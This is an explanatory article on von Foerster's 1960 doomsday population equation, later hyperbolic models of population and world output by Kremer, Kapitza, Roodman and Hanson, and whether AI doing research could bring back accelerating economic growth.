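# Von Foerster's Doomsday Equation and the Debate over AI and Explosive Economic Growth

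## What did the 1960 "Doomsday" paper claim, and how does its equation work?

The doomsday equation is a formula for world population that reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) obtained it in *Doomsday*, an article in *Science*, by fitting a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates. The date has passed with about 8.3 billion people alive, and population had fallen below the curve long before. Interest in the formula has continued because researchers later fitted the same kind of curve to world economic output, and some used the results to argue that advanced AI could make economic growth accelerate sharply.

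Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. The historian MacEachern (2026) writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were von Foerster's students, though all three signed the 1960 paper as staff of the university's electrical engineering department.

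### Two kinds of growth

Exponential growth happens at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time never changes. Money in an account at fixed interest grows this way. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the size of the thing growing, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table below starts both from the formula's figure for the beginning of 1960, about 2.8 billion people, and gives them the same first doubling time.

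| Population (billions) | Exponential: years to double | Year completed | Hyperbolic: years to double | Year completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 to 5.6 | 34 | 1993 | 34 | 1993 |
| 5.6 to 11 | 34 | 2027 | 17 | 2010 |
| 11 to 22 | 34 | 2061 | 8 | 2018 |
| 22 to 45 | 34 | 2094 | 4 | 2022 |
| 45 to 89 | 34 | 2128 | 2 | 2024 |

Each hyperbolic doubling takes about half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1. The date at which a hyperbolic formula reaches infinity is called its finite-time singularity. No population can be infinite, so the formula must fail before that date.

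Even if nobody died, a population could not grow faster than its birth rate, and national birth rates have seldom gone much above 50 births a year per 1,000 people, or 5%. The doomsday equation requires growth of 5% a year once twenty years remain before doomsday. On this rough calculation, the equation had to fail by about the start of 2007, whatever happened to food, land or technology.

### The derivation

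The derivation starts from a textbook rule. Let N be the number of people and a the growth rate, meaning births minus deaths per person per year. Then the population changes at the rate

dN/dt = aN

If a stays constant, the solution is exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 0.69/a years.

Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and make easier prey. The simplest version is a = a₀ − a₁N. It produces the logistic curve, an S-shape in which the population climbs quickly at first and then levels off at N = a₀/a₁, where a reaches zero. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this assumption for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes.

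For human beings they assumed the opposite. Animals that cannot communicate well, they argued, play something close to a zero-sum game against one another, in which one animal's gain is another's loss. People can communicate, so they form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole population behaves like a single player whose only opponent is nature. A larger population would then make a stronger coalition, better able to ward off hazards and improve living conditions. On that view the growth rate should rise with N, and the authors wrote

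a = a₀N^(1/k)

leaving the data to settle the constants a₀ and k. Putting this into the first equation gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

To solve it, collect the terms in N on one side, as N^(−1 − 1/k) dN = a₀ dt, and integrate both sides. The result is kN^(−1/k) = a₀(t₀ − t), where t₀ is the constant of integration, written as a date. Rearranging gives the doomsday equation:

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k

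The denominator is the time left until t₀, raised to the power k. As that time runs out, the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. The paper calls t₀ "doomsday" and the time left "dooms-time". The growth rate is k divided by the time left, so it also increases without limit.

The infinity comes entirely from the assumption about a. Any positive power of N in the growth rate, however small, produces a singularity at some finite date, and a weaker dependence only postpones it. The equation includes population size, N, but no measure of communication or coalitions. A good fit would therefore support the idea that growth speeds up as population rises, but it could not show that communication was the reason.

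### Fitting the curve

To test the idea the authors collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed merely to copy another source. (They left 1958 itself out of the calculations.) Their references for these figures are the *Encyclopedia Americana* and *The World Almanac*. Nobody took a census of the ancient world, so the early figures are reconstructions. The authors then used least squares, which picks the constants that make the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible in total, and found:

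- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The typical gap between curve and data (the root mean square deviation) was about 7%.

At the start of 1960, for example, 66.87 years remained until the doomsday date. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives about 64.1, and dividing 1.79 × 10^11 by 64.1 gives about 2.8 billion people. The true figure was roughly 3 billion, so the formula was low by about its usual margin of error. The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99/66.87, or 1.5%, for that year.

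"Doomsday" gives the doubling time as (1 − 2^(−1/k)) × (t₀ − t). With k = 0.99, this is 0.50 of the time left, which was 34 years in 1960. The printed article has 0.445 instead of 0.50, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but none of its other results depends on that figure.

The value of k deserves more attention than the date. The authors first described the growth rate as a "weak function" of population, but a k of 0.99 makes the dependence strong. The growth rate is then almost exactly proportional to population, so doubling the population roughly doubles the percentage growth rate.

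The ±5.5 years is the uncertainty in t₀ if the curve has the right form. It doesn't allow for the possibility that the form stops holding. As a historical check on the form, von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the population evidence of his day to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Charlemagne's error would have been about a quarter of the time left until doomsday, and Napoleon's about a seventh. If these calculations are right, the curve had been fairly stable for a thousand years, which counts in its favour.

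"Doomsday" also states that its own forecast extrapolates only 4% beyond the last observation. That is correct in calendar years, but the population extrapolation runs from under 3 billion to infinity. The paper's graph uses logarithmic scales, on which the data points fall along a straight line and the last 66 years before the predicted date would need an infinitely long sheet of paper.

Run backwards, the formula gives a population of about 200,000 a million years ago. It places the first human being, the date at which N = 1, about 200 billion years ago, when astronomers of the time thought the universe was some 24 billion years old (the present estimate is 13.8 billion). The authors explained that the assumption of communication loses its meaning so far back, in effect admitting that the formula holds only as long as that assumption does.

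### "Squeezed to death"

The article closes with the population debate of its day, in which pessimists in the tradition of Thomas Malthus expected population to outgrow the food supply and optimists expected technology to keep up. Von Foerster and colleagues agreed with the optimists about food, reasoning that technology had kept pace for a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more. But they argued that this success let the population keep growing along the curve, so people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

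They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population at a chosen level much as a thermostat holds temperature. They cared less about the level than about keeping it constant, which requires births to match deaths. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They mentioned proposals already in circulation, including legislation and heavy taxes on larger families, and also emigration into space, from which travellers could not return. Birth rates later fell without a global control mechanism. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, and population began to fall below the formula's predictions around 1993.

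### How seriously did von Foerster mean it?

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster chose the day as a joke because it was his birthday. The date is consistent with the fit, whose best estimate of 2026.87 falls in mid-November. But the error bar spans eleven years, from spring 2021 to spring 2032, so the fit gives little reason to prefer any one day over those near it.

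TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, a report published when the article came out, explained that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to the trouble that accelerating growth would bring.

It is less clear what von Foerster wanted people to do about it. MacEachern went through his archive and found that an early draft had humanity "choke" to death, which he later changed to the funnier "squeezed." Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria and rarely stopped performing in print, which once led to a misunderstanding. *Science* sent him a letter it was about to publish, and he took it for an attack and wrote a withering reply. He learned at the last moment that the letter was a joke and had to rewrite his answer in a hurry.

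The archive also holds a letter of November 1960 from a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the article in *Time*. She was middle-aged, had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again against her wishes. She wrote that the population problem would soon be under control if women could have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with all of it and would use what influence he had. MacEachern connects this exchange to an ambiguity in the article, where the peoplo-stat could mean either freely chosen birth control or coercion. The published article discusses laws and taxes but never mentions what women might want. Von Foerster's reply suggests he meant choice, but it is one private letter, and MacEachern does not treat it as settling the matter.

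The complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha, whose early career von Foerster supported, discussed the article with him and gives a different account in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). As Rocha remembers it, von Foerster wanted to show, tongue in cheek, how hopeless it is to model population with fixed laws, and to urge people to act before the planet's limits forced them to. The 1960 text does call for action, but the attack on fixed laws is harder to find. The article states with "considerable confidence" that a regularity of a hundred generations will last for three more, which is the kind of inference that Rocha says von Foerster was mocking. The confidence may have been part of the joke, or von Foerster's later work on systems that observe and change themselves may have influenced Rocha's memory of the conversation.

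### The argument in *Science*

On the day the article appeared, the *New York Times* reported that a physicist had "put a definite date on Doomsday", a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). Walt Kelly also worked the prediction into his comic strip *Pogo*. A year later Keay, a physicist writing in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, still remarked on the article's "startling impact" and credited the theory's success to a factor that earlier population studies had missed.

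Scientists also responded. The first letters, *Doomsday* by Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961), appeared in *Science* in March 1961. The letters and the reply from von Foerster and his coauthors filled eleven pages, about twice the length of the original article. In June the Princeton demographer Ansley Coale followed with a letter called "Population Density and Growth", which drew a reply longer than the letter itself. *Papers on World Population*, a bibliography by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, lists one more reply from the three authors, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", dated April 1962.

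The underlying disagreement was about method. Demographers projected future populations from fertility and mortality, and tended to assume that growth would stabilize. Von Foerster's side held that the calculation should also include people's ability to communicate and thereby expand the resources they live on, and they saw instability in the long record of population totals. Demographers treated the total as the result of many separate births and deaths, while in the doomsday equation the total itself determines the growth rate.

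The title of the 1962 reply refers to the distinction between a projection, which works out what follows from stated assumptions, and a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen. The original article's title is a forecast, complete with a weekday, but its subtitle is a projection that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown". Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, which has no term for choice, but it is less fair to the article, which ends with an appeal for people to make that choice.

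## Why did population follow the curve for so long, and why did it leave it?

Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that the growth rate rises with population, and they suggested communication as the reason but did not test it. An economic explanation came 33 years later, when Kremer derived almost the same equation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He combined a theory of where inventions come from with Malthus's theory of what limits population.

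### People, ideas and food

Economists call ideas nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everybody else. A field can feed only so many people, but a better way of ploughing works on every field at once, and it costs the same to invent whether a thousand people go on to use it or a billion. Suppose that each person has the same small chance of inventing something. Then twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Kremer wrote this as

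(dA/dt)/A = gp

where A is the level of technology, p is population and g is the research productivity of an average person. The left side is the percentage rate at which technology improves.

The Malthusian part concerns food. Output depends on technology, people and land, and the amount of land stays the same, so

Y = Ap^α, with α between 0 and 1

Because α is less than 1, extra people add less and less. If α is 2/3, for example, eight times as many people on the same land produce only four times as much, and each of them gets half of what people had before. Kremer assumed that population grows when income per person is above a certain level, ȳ, and shrinks when it is below. (This is the income at which births just balance deaths, which may be higher than bare survival requires.) Population therefore settles at

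p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Better technology raises the number of people and leaves their standard of living where it was. With α at 2/3, a doubling of A makes room for eight times as many people, and population grows three times as fast as technology. For any α, the population growth rate is 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology. Since the growth rate of technology is gp,

(dp/dt)/p = [g/(1−α)] × p

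The percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population. This is the doomsday equation with k equal to 1, close to the 0.99 fitted in 1960, and it also makes population infinite at a finite date.

Technology spreads, so a country's wealth doesn't depend only on the size of its own population. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use what people elsewhere have invented. The equation applies to the whole group of people who share ideas, even if the ideas take centuries to travel. A larger population can therefore mean faster progress for the group, even though some of the most populous countries have been among the poorest.

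The assumption that each inventor improves technology by a fixed percentage may also seem arbitrary, so Kremer tried a more general version proposed by the economist Charles Jones. If each invention adds only a fixed amount to A, the growth rate of population rises with p^(2/3) instead of p (again with α at 2/3). Growth is still hyperbolic, so the general shape of the curve doesn't depend on the growth rate being exactly proportional to population.

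### A million years of estimates

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates that begin with about 125,000 *Homo erectus* in one million BCE and end with 5.3 billion people in 1990. Population grew less than 0.001% a year before farming, 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, 0.073% a year from then until 1600, and 2% a year in the 1960s.

Across the whole record, annual population growth rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. The 1960 equation implies nearly the same slope, about 0.53. Some agreement is expected, because both fits cover much of the same history.

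The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates when all periods are weighted equally, and for 62% when Kremer weights long periods more heavily. Some of the misses have obvious causes. The Mongol conquests reduced China's population from 115 million to 86 million in the thirteenth century, the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth, and the Thirty Years' War coincided with the fall of the Ming dynasty in the seventeenth.

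The early population figures are rough. Kremer argues that random errors would work against the model, because undercounting one period makes growth into the next look too fast, which pairs a small population with a high growth rate. His argument covers random errors but not systematic errors from guesswork, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel has since argued that the ancient data are too unreliable for this kind of test.

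Another problem is that better data would not show whether larger populations sped up technology, or technology sped up for other reasons and population followed. Telling these apart requires comparing societies of different sizes that had no contact with each other.

### Five isolated regions

Around 10,000 BCE, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If these regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster.

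By 1500, the five isolated regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120.

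He also tried to predict population densities. He chose the model's research constant to match the Old World's density, then calculated the others.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

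The prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. The constant that matches the Old World is also about six times the one Kremer got from the world population series. He lists possible reasons, including a wrong starting population and differences in land quality, and accepts that the model itself may be wrong.

The comparison is good evidence that progress did not speed up everywhere regardless of population, since Tasmania would then have kept pace with Eurasia. It is weaker evidence that the number of inventors made the difference. It covers only five places, and the odds of 1 in 120 assume that nothing else that helps progress varies with land area. Larger landmasses also tend to have more plants and animals suited to farming, which could have produced the same ranking.

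### When population left the curve

The table below compares the 1960 formula with United Nations estimates. Populations are mid-year values in billions, and growth rates are annual averages over the following ten years.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Formula's growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
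| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | – | – |

Actual population growth peaked in the 1960s, when it was faster than the formula predicted, and fell below the formula's rate only in the 1970s. By then the population was about 12% above the formula's figure, and the gap took roughly two decades to close. The formula's figure passed the actual population between mid-1993 and mid-1994.

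This explains why the forecast looked so good for so long. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" The formula gives 3.6 billion people for that year, and there were about 4.1 billion. Umpleby's 1987 letter to the same journal was correctly titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Rocha, the economist Javier Birchenall's anniversary assessment, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark" (*Science*, 2026), covers both the forecast's early successes and its eventual failure. Rocha's only complaint is that it misses the joke. Once population fell below the curve, the gap widened very fast. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that by the end of 2025 the formula had population doubling every six months.

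The equation's early success was partly luck. Gibbs recounts that in the middle of the twentieth century, medicine, sanitation and better food supplies quickly lowered death rates in many countries while birth rates stayed high. This first half of the demographic transition pushed population above the curve. In the second half, birth rates fell, which brought population back to the curve and then below it. For a few decades the two effects roughly cancelled out, so the close match in 1990 is weak evidence that the old pattern still held.

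The date of the break also depends on which curve is used. In *A world population growth model*, the political scientist Taagepera (2014) fitted a hyperbolic formula only to the years 400 to 1900. The formula reaches infinity in 1980 and matches most of those fifteen centuries to within 5%, but it gives 4.2 billion people for 1960, when there were 3.0 billion. Taagepera thinks the departure began soon after 1900, and that von Foerster's 1960 paper arrived at a later doomsday because it included data from a slowdown already under way.

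*Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth*, a 2025 paper, uses a different method and gives a different date for the change, about 1966. It looks for stretches of the record that follow a simple rule before fitting any curve. Since 1966, the growth rate has fallen roughly in a straight line as population has risen. This is the logistic assumption, which von Foerster and colleagues thought suitable for fruit flies. A related paper, *Global population*, also finds earlier breaks, including one at the fall of the Roman Empire. If those breaks are real, the long hyperbola was an average over several patterns.

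### Why growth slowed

Kremer's simple model can't produce a slowdown, because population in it adjusts to new technology at once. In his fuller version, population takes time to adjust. Technology improves faster and faster as population rises, but people can have children only so quickly, so population eventually falls behind and income per person begins to climb. Kremer then assumes that population growth rises with income up to a point and falls beyond it. Higher wages mean that parents, especially women, give up more income for the time they spend on children, and parents also invest more in each child's education. The model therefore ends in a demographic transition caused by prosperity rather than famine.

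Kremer's model explains why incomes must eventually rise, but it assumes, without explaining why, that richer people have smaller families. Kremer based that assumption on studies of actual fertility.

The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza took a more direct route in the 1990s. When k is 1, the doomsday equation says that the number of people added each year is C/(t₀ − t)², where C is a constant. Kapitza added a second constant, τ, to the denominator:

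dN/dt = C/[(t₁ − t)² + τ²]

The denominator can no longer reach zero, so the infinity disappears. The solution is

N = (C/τ) × arccot[(t₁ − t)/τ]

Long before the date t₁, this is almost the same as the old hyperbola. The yearly increase is greatest at t₁, and population then levels off at πC/τ. Kapitza estimated C at about 186 billion, t₁ at 2007 and τ at 42 years, which gives a ceiling of about 14 billion.

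This formula describes the transition neatly with one extra constant but doesn't explain it. Growth depends on the calendar date, and the formula includes neither income nor technology. The ceiling also depends heavily on the choice of formula. Taagepera's curve, which also starts as a hyperbola and then flattens, levels off at 10.2 billion. For the middle of 2026, Kapitza's formula gives 8.9 billion and Taagepera's 8.1 billion. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the actual figure at around 8.3 billion. Both estimates are fairly close, yet the two formulas' ceilings are nearly 4 billion people apart.

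In *Introduction to Social Macrodynamics* (2006), Andrey Korotayev, Artemy Malkov and Daria Khalturina propose a causal model of population growth. Its variables are population (N), the surplus each person produces above subsistence (S), and the literate share of the population (L).

dN/dt = aSN(1 − L)

dS/dt = bNS

dL/dt = cSL(1 − L)

In the first equation, surplus speeds up population growth and literacy slows it down. The second is Kremer's idea that more people produce more ideas, with surplus standing in for technology. In the third, literacy spreads faster in a richer society, until everyone can read. When few people can read, N and S drive each other up and growth is hyperbolic. Later, surplus pays for schools, and educated parents have fewer children.

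Compared with Kremer's model, this one includes a specific cause for the fall in fertility, and that cause arises from the same loop that caused the acceleration. But the constants a, b and c were chosen to match the data, and the factor (1 − L) makes growth stop at 100% literacy by assumption, not as a result derived from the rest of the model.

Recent births suggest that population no longer follows the curve. James (2026), in *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children*, puts the world average at about 2.2 children per woman today. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, and somewhat more where many children die young. The UN expects the world to fall below replacement around 2050, but IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis that puts it there already. An editorial in *Science*, *the demographic future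 that we do not know about* (2025), estimated that about two-thirds of people live in countries below replacement. The decline extends well beyond rich countries. Women in Mexico had about seven children each in 1970 and 1.6 in 2023, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*.

World population is still growing because the large generations born earlier are still having children. If fertility stays below replacement, though, the population will eventually shrink. In both Kapitza's formula and the literacy model, growth can fall to zero but never below it. Kremer's fuller model allows a decline if population growth turns negative at high incomes.

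### Could AI take the place of the missing people?

Kremer's loop is also the basis of an argument about AI. For most of history, extra output fed extra people, some of whom had ideas that raised output again. Once people began to have fewer children than they could afford to feed, extra output went into higher incomes and more machinery. A tractor can replace farm workers but can't invent anything, so the link from output back to ideas became much weaker. On this account, economic growth stopped accelerating around 1960 because population growth did. AI systems able to do research would restore the link, because extra output would pay for more AI researchers, whose discoveries would raise output again.

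A shortage of people came too late to explain why productivity growth stopped rising. In Kremer's simple equation, progress depends on how many people there are, and until about 1993 there were more people than the doomsday curve required. A fall in births also takes time to matter, since a child not born in 1970 would have started a research career in the 1990s. But Jones had already pointed out by 1992 that productivity growth had been flat or falling since the Second World War.

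Falling fertility doesn't fully explain why population left the curve either. Population has grown from 3 billion to 8.3 billion since 1960, so under the simple equation technology should be improving almost three times as fast now as it was then. It isn't, so the equation fails even with actual population figures.

Jones argued that the growth rate of technology falls as technology advances, unless the number of researchers keeps rising. If he is right, the long-run rate of progress depends on how fast the population grows, not on how large it is. Smaller families would then slow progress, but only over generations, and countries can delay the effect by training a larger share of their people as researchers, as many have done. Societies were already spending money on schools and salaries to get more researchers, but the size of the population limits how many they can have.

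AI could remove that limit, and this part of the argument holds despite the problems with the date. Economists use formal models of AI as labour to study whether growth would then accelerate. The answer depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The research workforce grew throughout the decades in which productivity growth did not rise, so to speed up growth, AI would have to do more than offset the fall in birth rates.

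## Does the history of the world economy follow the same curve?

Output can keep rising without more people, so researchers turned from population to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, to find out whether the old pattern had survived the demographic transition. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Hanson (1998) argued that population had been a good measure of human abilities only while new abilities mainly led to more people. David Roodman, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also chose GWP in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), because output seemed a better guide than population to how much a society can innovate.

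### Where the early figures come from

Nobody measured world output before modern times. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) identifies only two serious attempts to estimate its long-run growth, one begun by the economic historian Angus Maddison and one by Brad DeLong.

Roodman's own series uses Maddison's figures where they exist, for the years 1 and 1000 and various dates from 1500 onwards. It begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence in 1990 dollars. That makes a GWP of $1.6 billion. To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. The Black Death shows the weakness of this assumption. Historians think that Europe's survivors became richer, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from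 $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400.

Early GWP is therefore mostly population multiplied by a nearly constant income. Between 10,000 BCE and 1700, output in the series grows about 250-fold, while population grows 150-fold and income per person rises by about two-thirds. The apparent hyperbola in early output is therefore little independent evidence that population followed one.

The population figures are not independent of one another either. Kremer, Maddison and Roodman all relied heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." DeLong (2026) calls the longest-run figures "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses" in *WEEK 2*, a page for a graduate course.

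### Roodman's model

The technical version of the work is Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Without randomness, its equation is

(dY/dt)/Y = sY^B + δ

where Y is GWP and the left side is its growth rate. The constant s sets the overall pace. B is the scale effect, which measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy, and δ is a constant drift, such as a slow loss of knowledge. If B is zero, growth is exponential. Any B above zero makes it hyperbolic, provided the economy is large enough to outgrow its losses. The 1960 population equation corresponds to a B of about 1.

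Roodman added randomness because history includes plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and in an accelerating system their effects last. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. The full equation is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

where dW is one tiny step of a random walk and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose this form for the random term because it gives exact formulas for the probability of every later level of output, and he accepts that it may misjudge how random history was. The method also copes with uneven data, whose first two observations are 5,000 years apart and last two only nine. And he hoped that randomness would make the infinity possible instead of certain.

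To fit the model, Roodman calculated how probable each observation was given the one before it, and chose the constants that made the whole series most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. His preferred version starts in 10,000 BCE, uses roughly one observation per decade after 1950, and gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of the newest.

The estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. Among simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE, one explodes before 3000 BCE and others still have not by 5000 CE. In simulations that start from the actual GWP of 2019, $73.6 trillion, the median date of explosion is 2047. The 95% range for that median is ±16 years, but individual simulated histories can explode outside it.

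The modelled chance that output never explodes is about 10^-69, so an explosion remains almost certain in the model even with randomness added. But this figure depends on the equation being right and staying right. Roodman notes that his simulations allow for random events and imprecise constants, but not for a mistake in the form of the model. If there is even a one-in-ten chance that the equation no longer applies, the chance of no explosion is at least roughly one in ten, however small the modelled figure.

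### Where the model fails

Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and comparing its simulations with what happened next. If the model were right, actual output would fall anywhere in the simulated range, with no pattern from one date to the next. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, and all four observations since 1990 were low.

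Growth rates follow the same pattern. Roodman's preferred equation gives the fitted rates in the table below, based on the level of output at the start of each period.

| Period | Fitted growth rate at start | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1970 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 1970–1990 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
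| 1990–2010 | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

For well over a century, output grew faster than the equation implies, and then it grew more slowly than the equation implies. Population did much the same on a shorter timescale. These deviations look small on a graph that covers 12,000 years, but they include the whole industrial era, the period with the best data.

The gap has since widened. At the 2019 level of output, the equation implies growth of about 7% a year, but the actual rate was 2.9%. Roodman's fitted line reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require average growth of about 11% a year from 2019. On that line, output would rise by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026. World growth has averaged roughly 3% a year, including the pandemic slump of 2020, so output has risen by only about a fifth. On a rough calculation, the model's random shocks would produce seven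 years this slow about one time in six, so the shortfall is not decisive by itself, but it matters more because it follows four low results in a row.

The predicted date has also moved later. Using data only through 2000, Roodman's model gave a median explosion date of 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved that date to 2047, still almost thirty years away.

### From 1 to 4 to 36

Roodman still took the curve seriously, because standard economic theory can produce it. He gives the example of an economy with one unit each of labour, capital (such as machines and buildings), skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double the labour, capital and skills, which alone would double output. They also double technology, which doubles output again, so it rises from 1 to 4.

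The next generation has four times as much output to invest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Tripling both the inputs and the technology multiplies output by nine, from 4 to 36. Another round would take each input from 6 to 42 and output to 1,764. Output grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold.

If technology had stayed at 1, output would have gone from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, which is exponential growth. Growth accelerates only if the inputs are accumulable, meaning that people can increase them by investing output, and returns are increasing, meaning that doubling every input, including technology, more than doubles output. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* applies the same principle to AI.

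Textbook models rule out the explosion by assumption. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, labour and technology grow at fixed rates however rich the economy becomes, which keeps overall growth steady. The assumption has some support, because income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. But Roodman argues that no simple theory explains why growth should have been so steady, whereas the theory of acceleration is straightforward.

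The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results are highly sensitive to the returns to accumulable inputs. If those returns are slightly too weak, growth settles down, and if they are slightly too strong, output races to infinity. How close the world is to the threshold between these outcomes depends on how fast ideas become harder to find. In Roodman's illustrative economy, explosion remains possible unless each 1% advance in technology makes a dollar of research at least 9% less productive. He estimates the American figure at about 3%, well below 9%.

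However, that margin depends on treating population as an input that grows with output, which it has not done since the demographic transition. If population grows independently of output and the rest of Roodman's example is unchanged, the threshold in his formula falls from 9% to about 1.6%. The American figure is then on the side of steady growth. So the theory can explain both the long acceleration and its end.

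Roodman also tried a version in which production depletes natural resources, which start out plentiful and renew themselves by 0.1% a year. At first the extra resources bring the economic explosion forward by about a thousand years. Then the booming economy consumes them faster than they recover, and output collapses to nearly zero. This is not a forecast, because Roodman picked the depletion rate for illustration and the people in the simulation never change their behaviour as resources run out. But it shows that an economy can accelerate for thousands of years without output growing to infinity. Roodman concluded that the long-run danger is instability in either direction.

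### Growth in phases

Hanson read the same history as a series of separate exponential phases. In his account, a new, faster-growing kind of economy starts small inside the old one and eventually outgrows it. His 2000 revision has three phases.

| Phase | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

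Hanson's phase model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the phase model should fit better, because it has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola like von Foerster's has three. It also did poorly on recent growth. Industry takes over slowly in the model, and halfway through that transition, in 2020, the world economy should have been growing by about 5.5% a year.

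Hanson's phases don't rule out another acceleration. Each phase grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next jump were similar in size, output would double every one to three weeks, and Hanson thought the change could come within a century. Because there have been so few past jumps, this projection is closer to an illustration than an estimate. When he refitted the model using only data up to 1900, it predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, while actual growth was 37-fold.

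### Garfinkel's critique

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, questioned whether growth had been accelerating before the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. He began by pointing out that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population data for 10,000 to 400 BCE all came from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who disagreed with Garfinkel's conclusion, largely accepted this point. He noted that the apparent speed-up after the year 1 depends on the population estimate for that year. In Roodman's series, output grows by about 0.04% a year before the year 1 and 0.08% a year from then until 1500. But raising the figure for the year 1 by 75%, the margin of error Roodman used for that date, makes the two rates almost equal.

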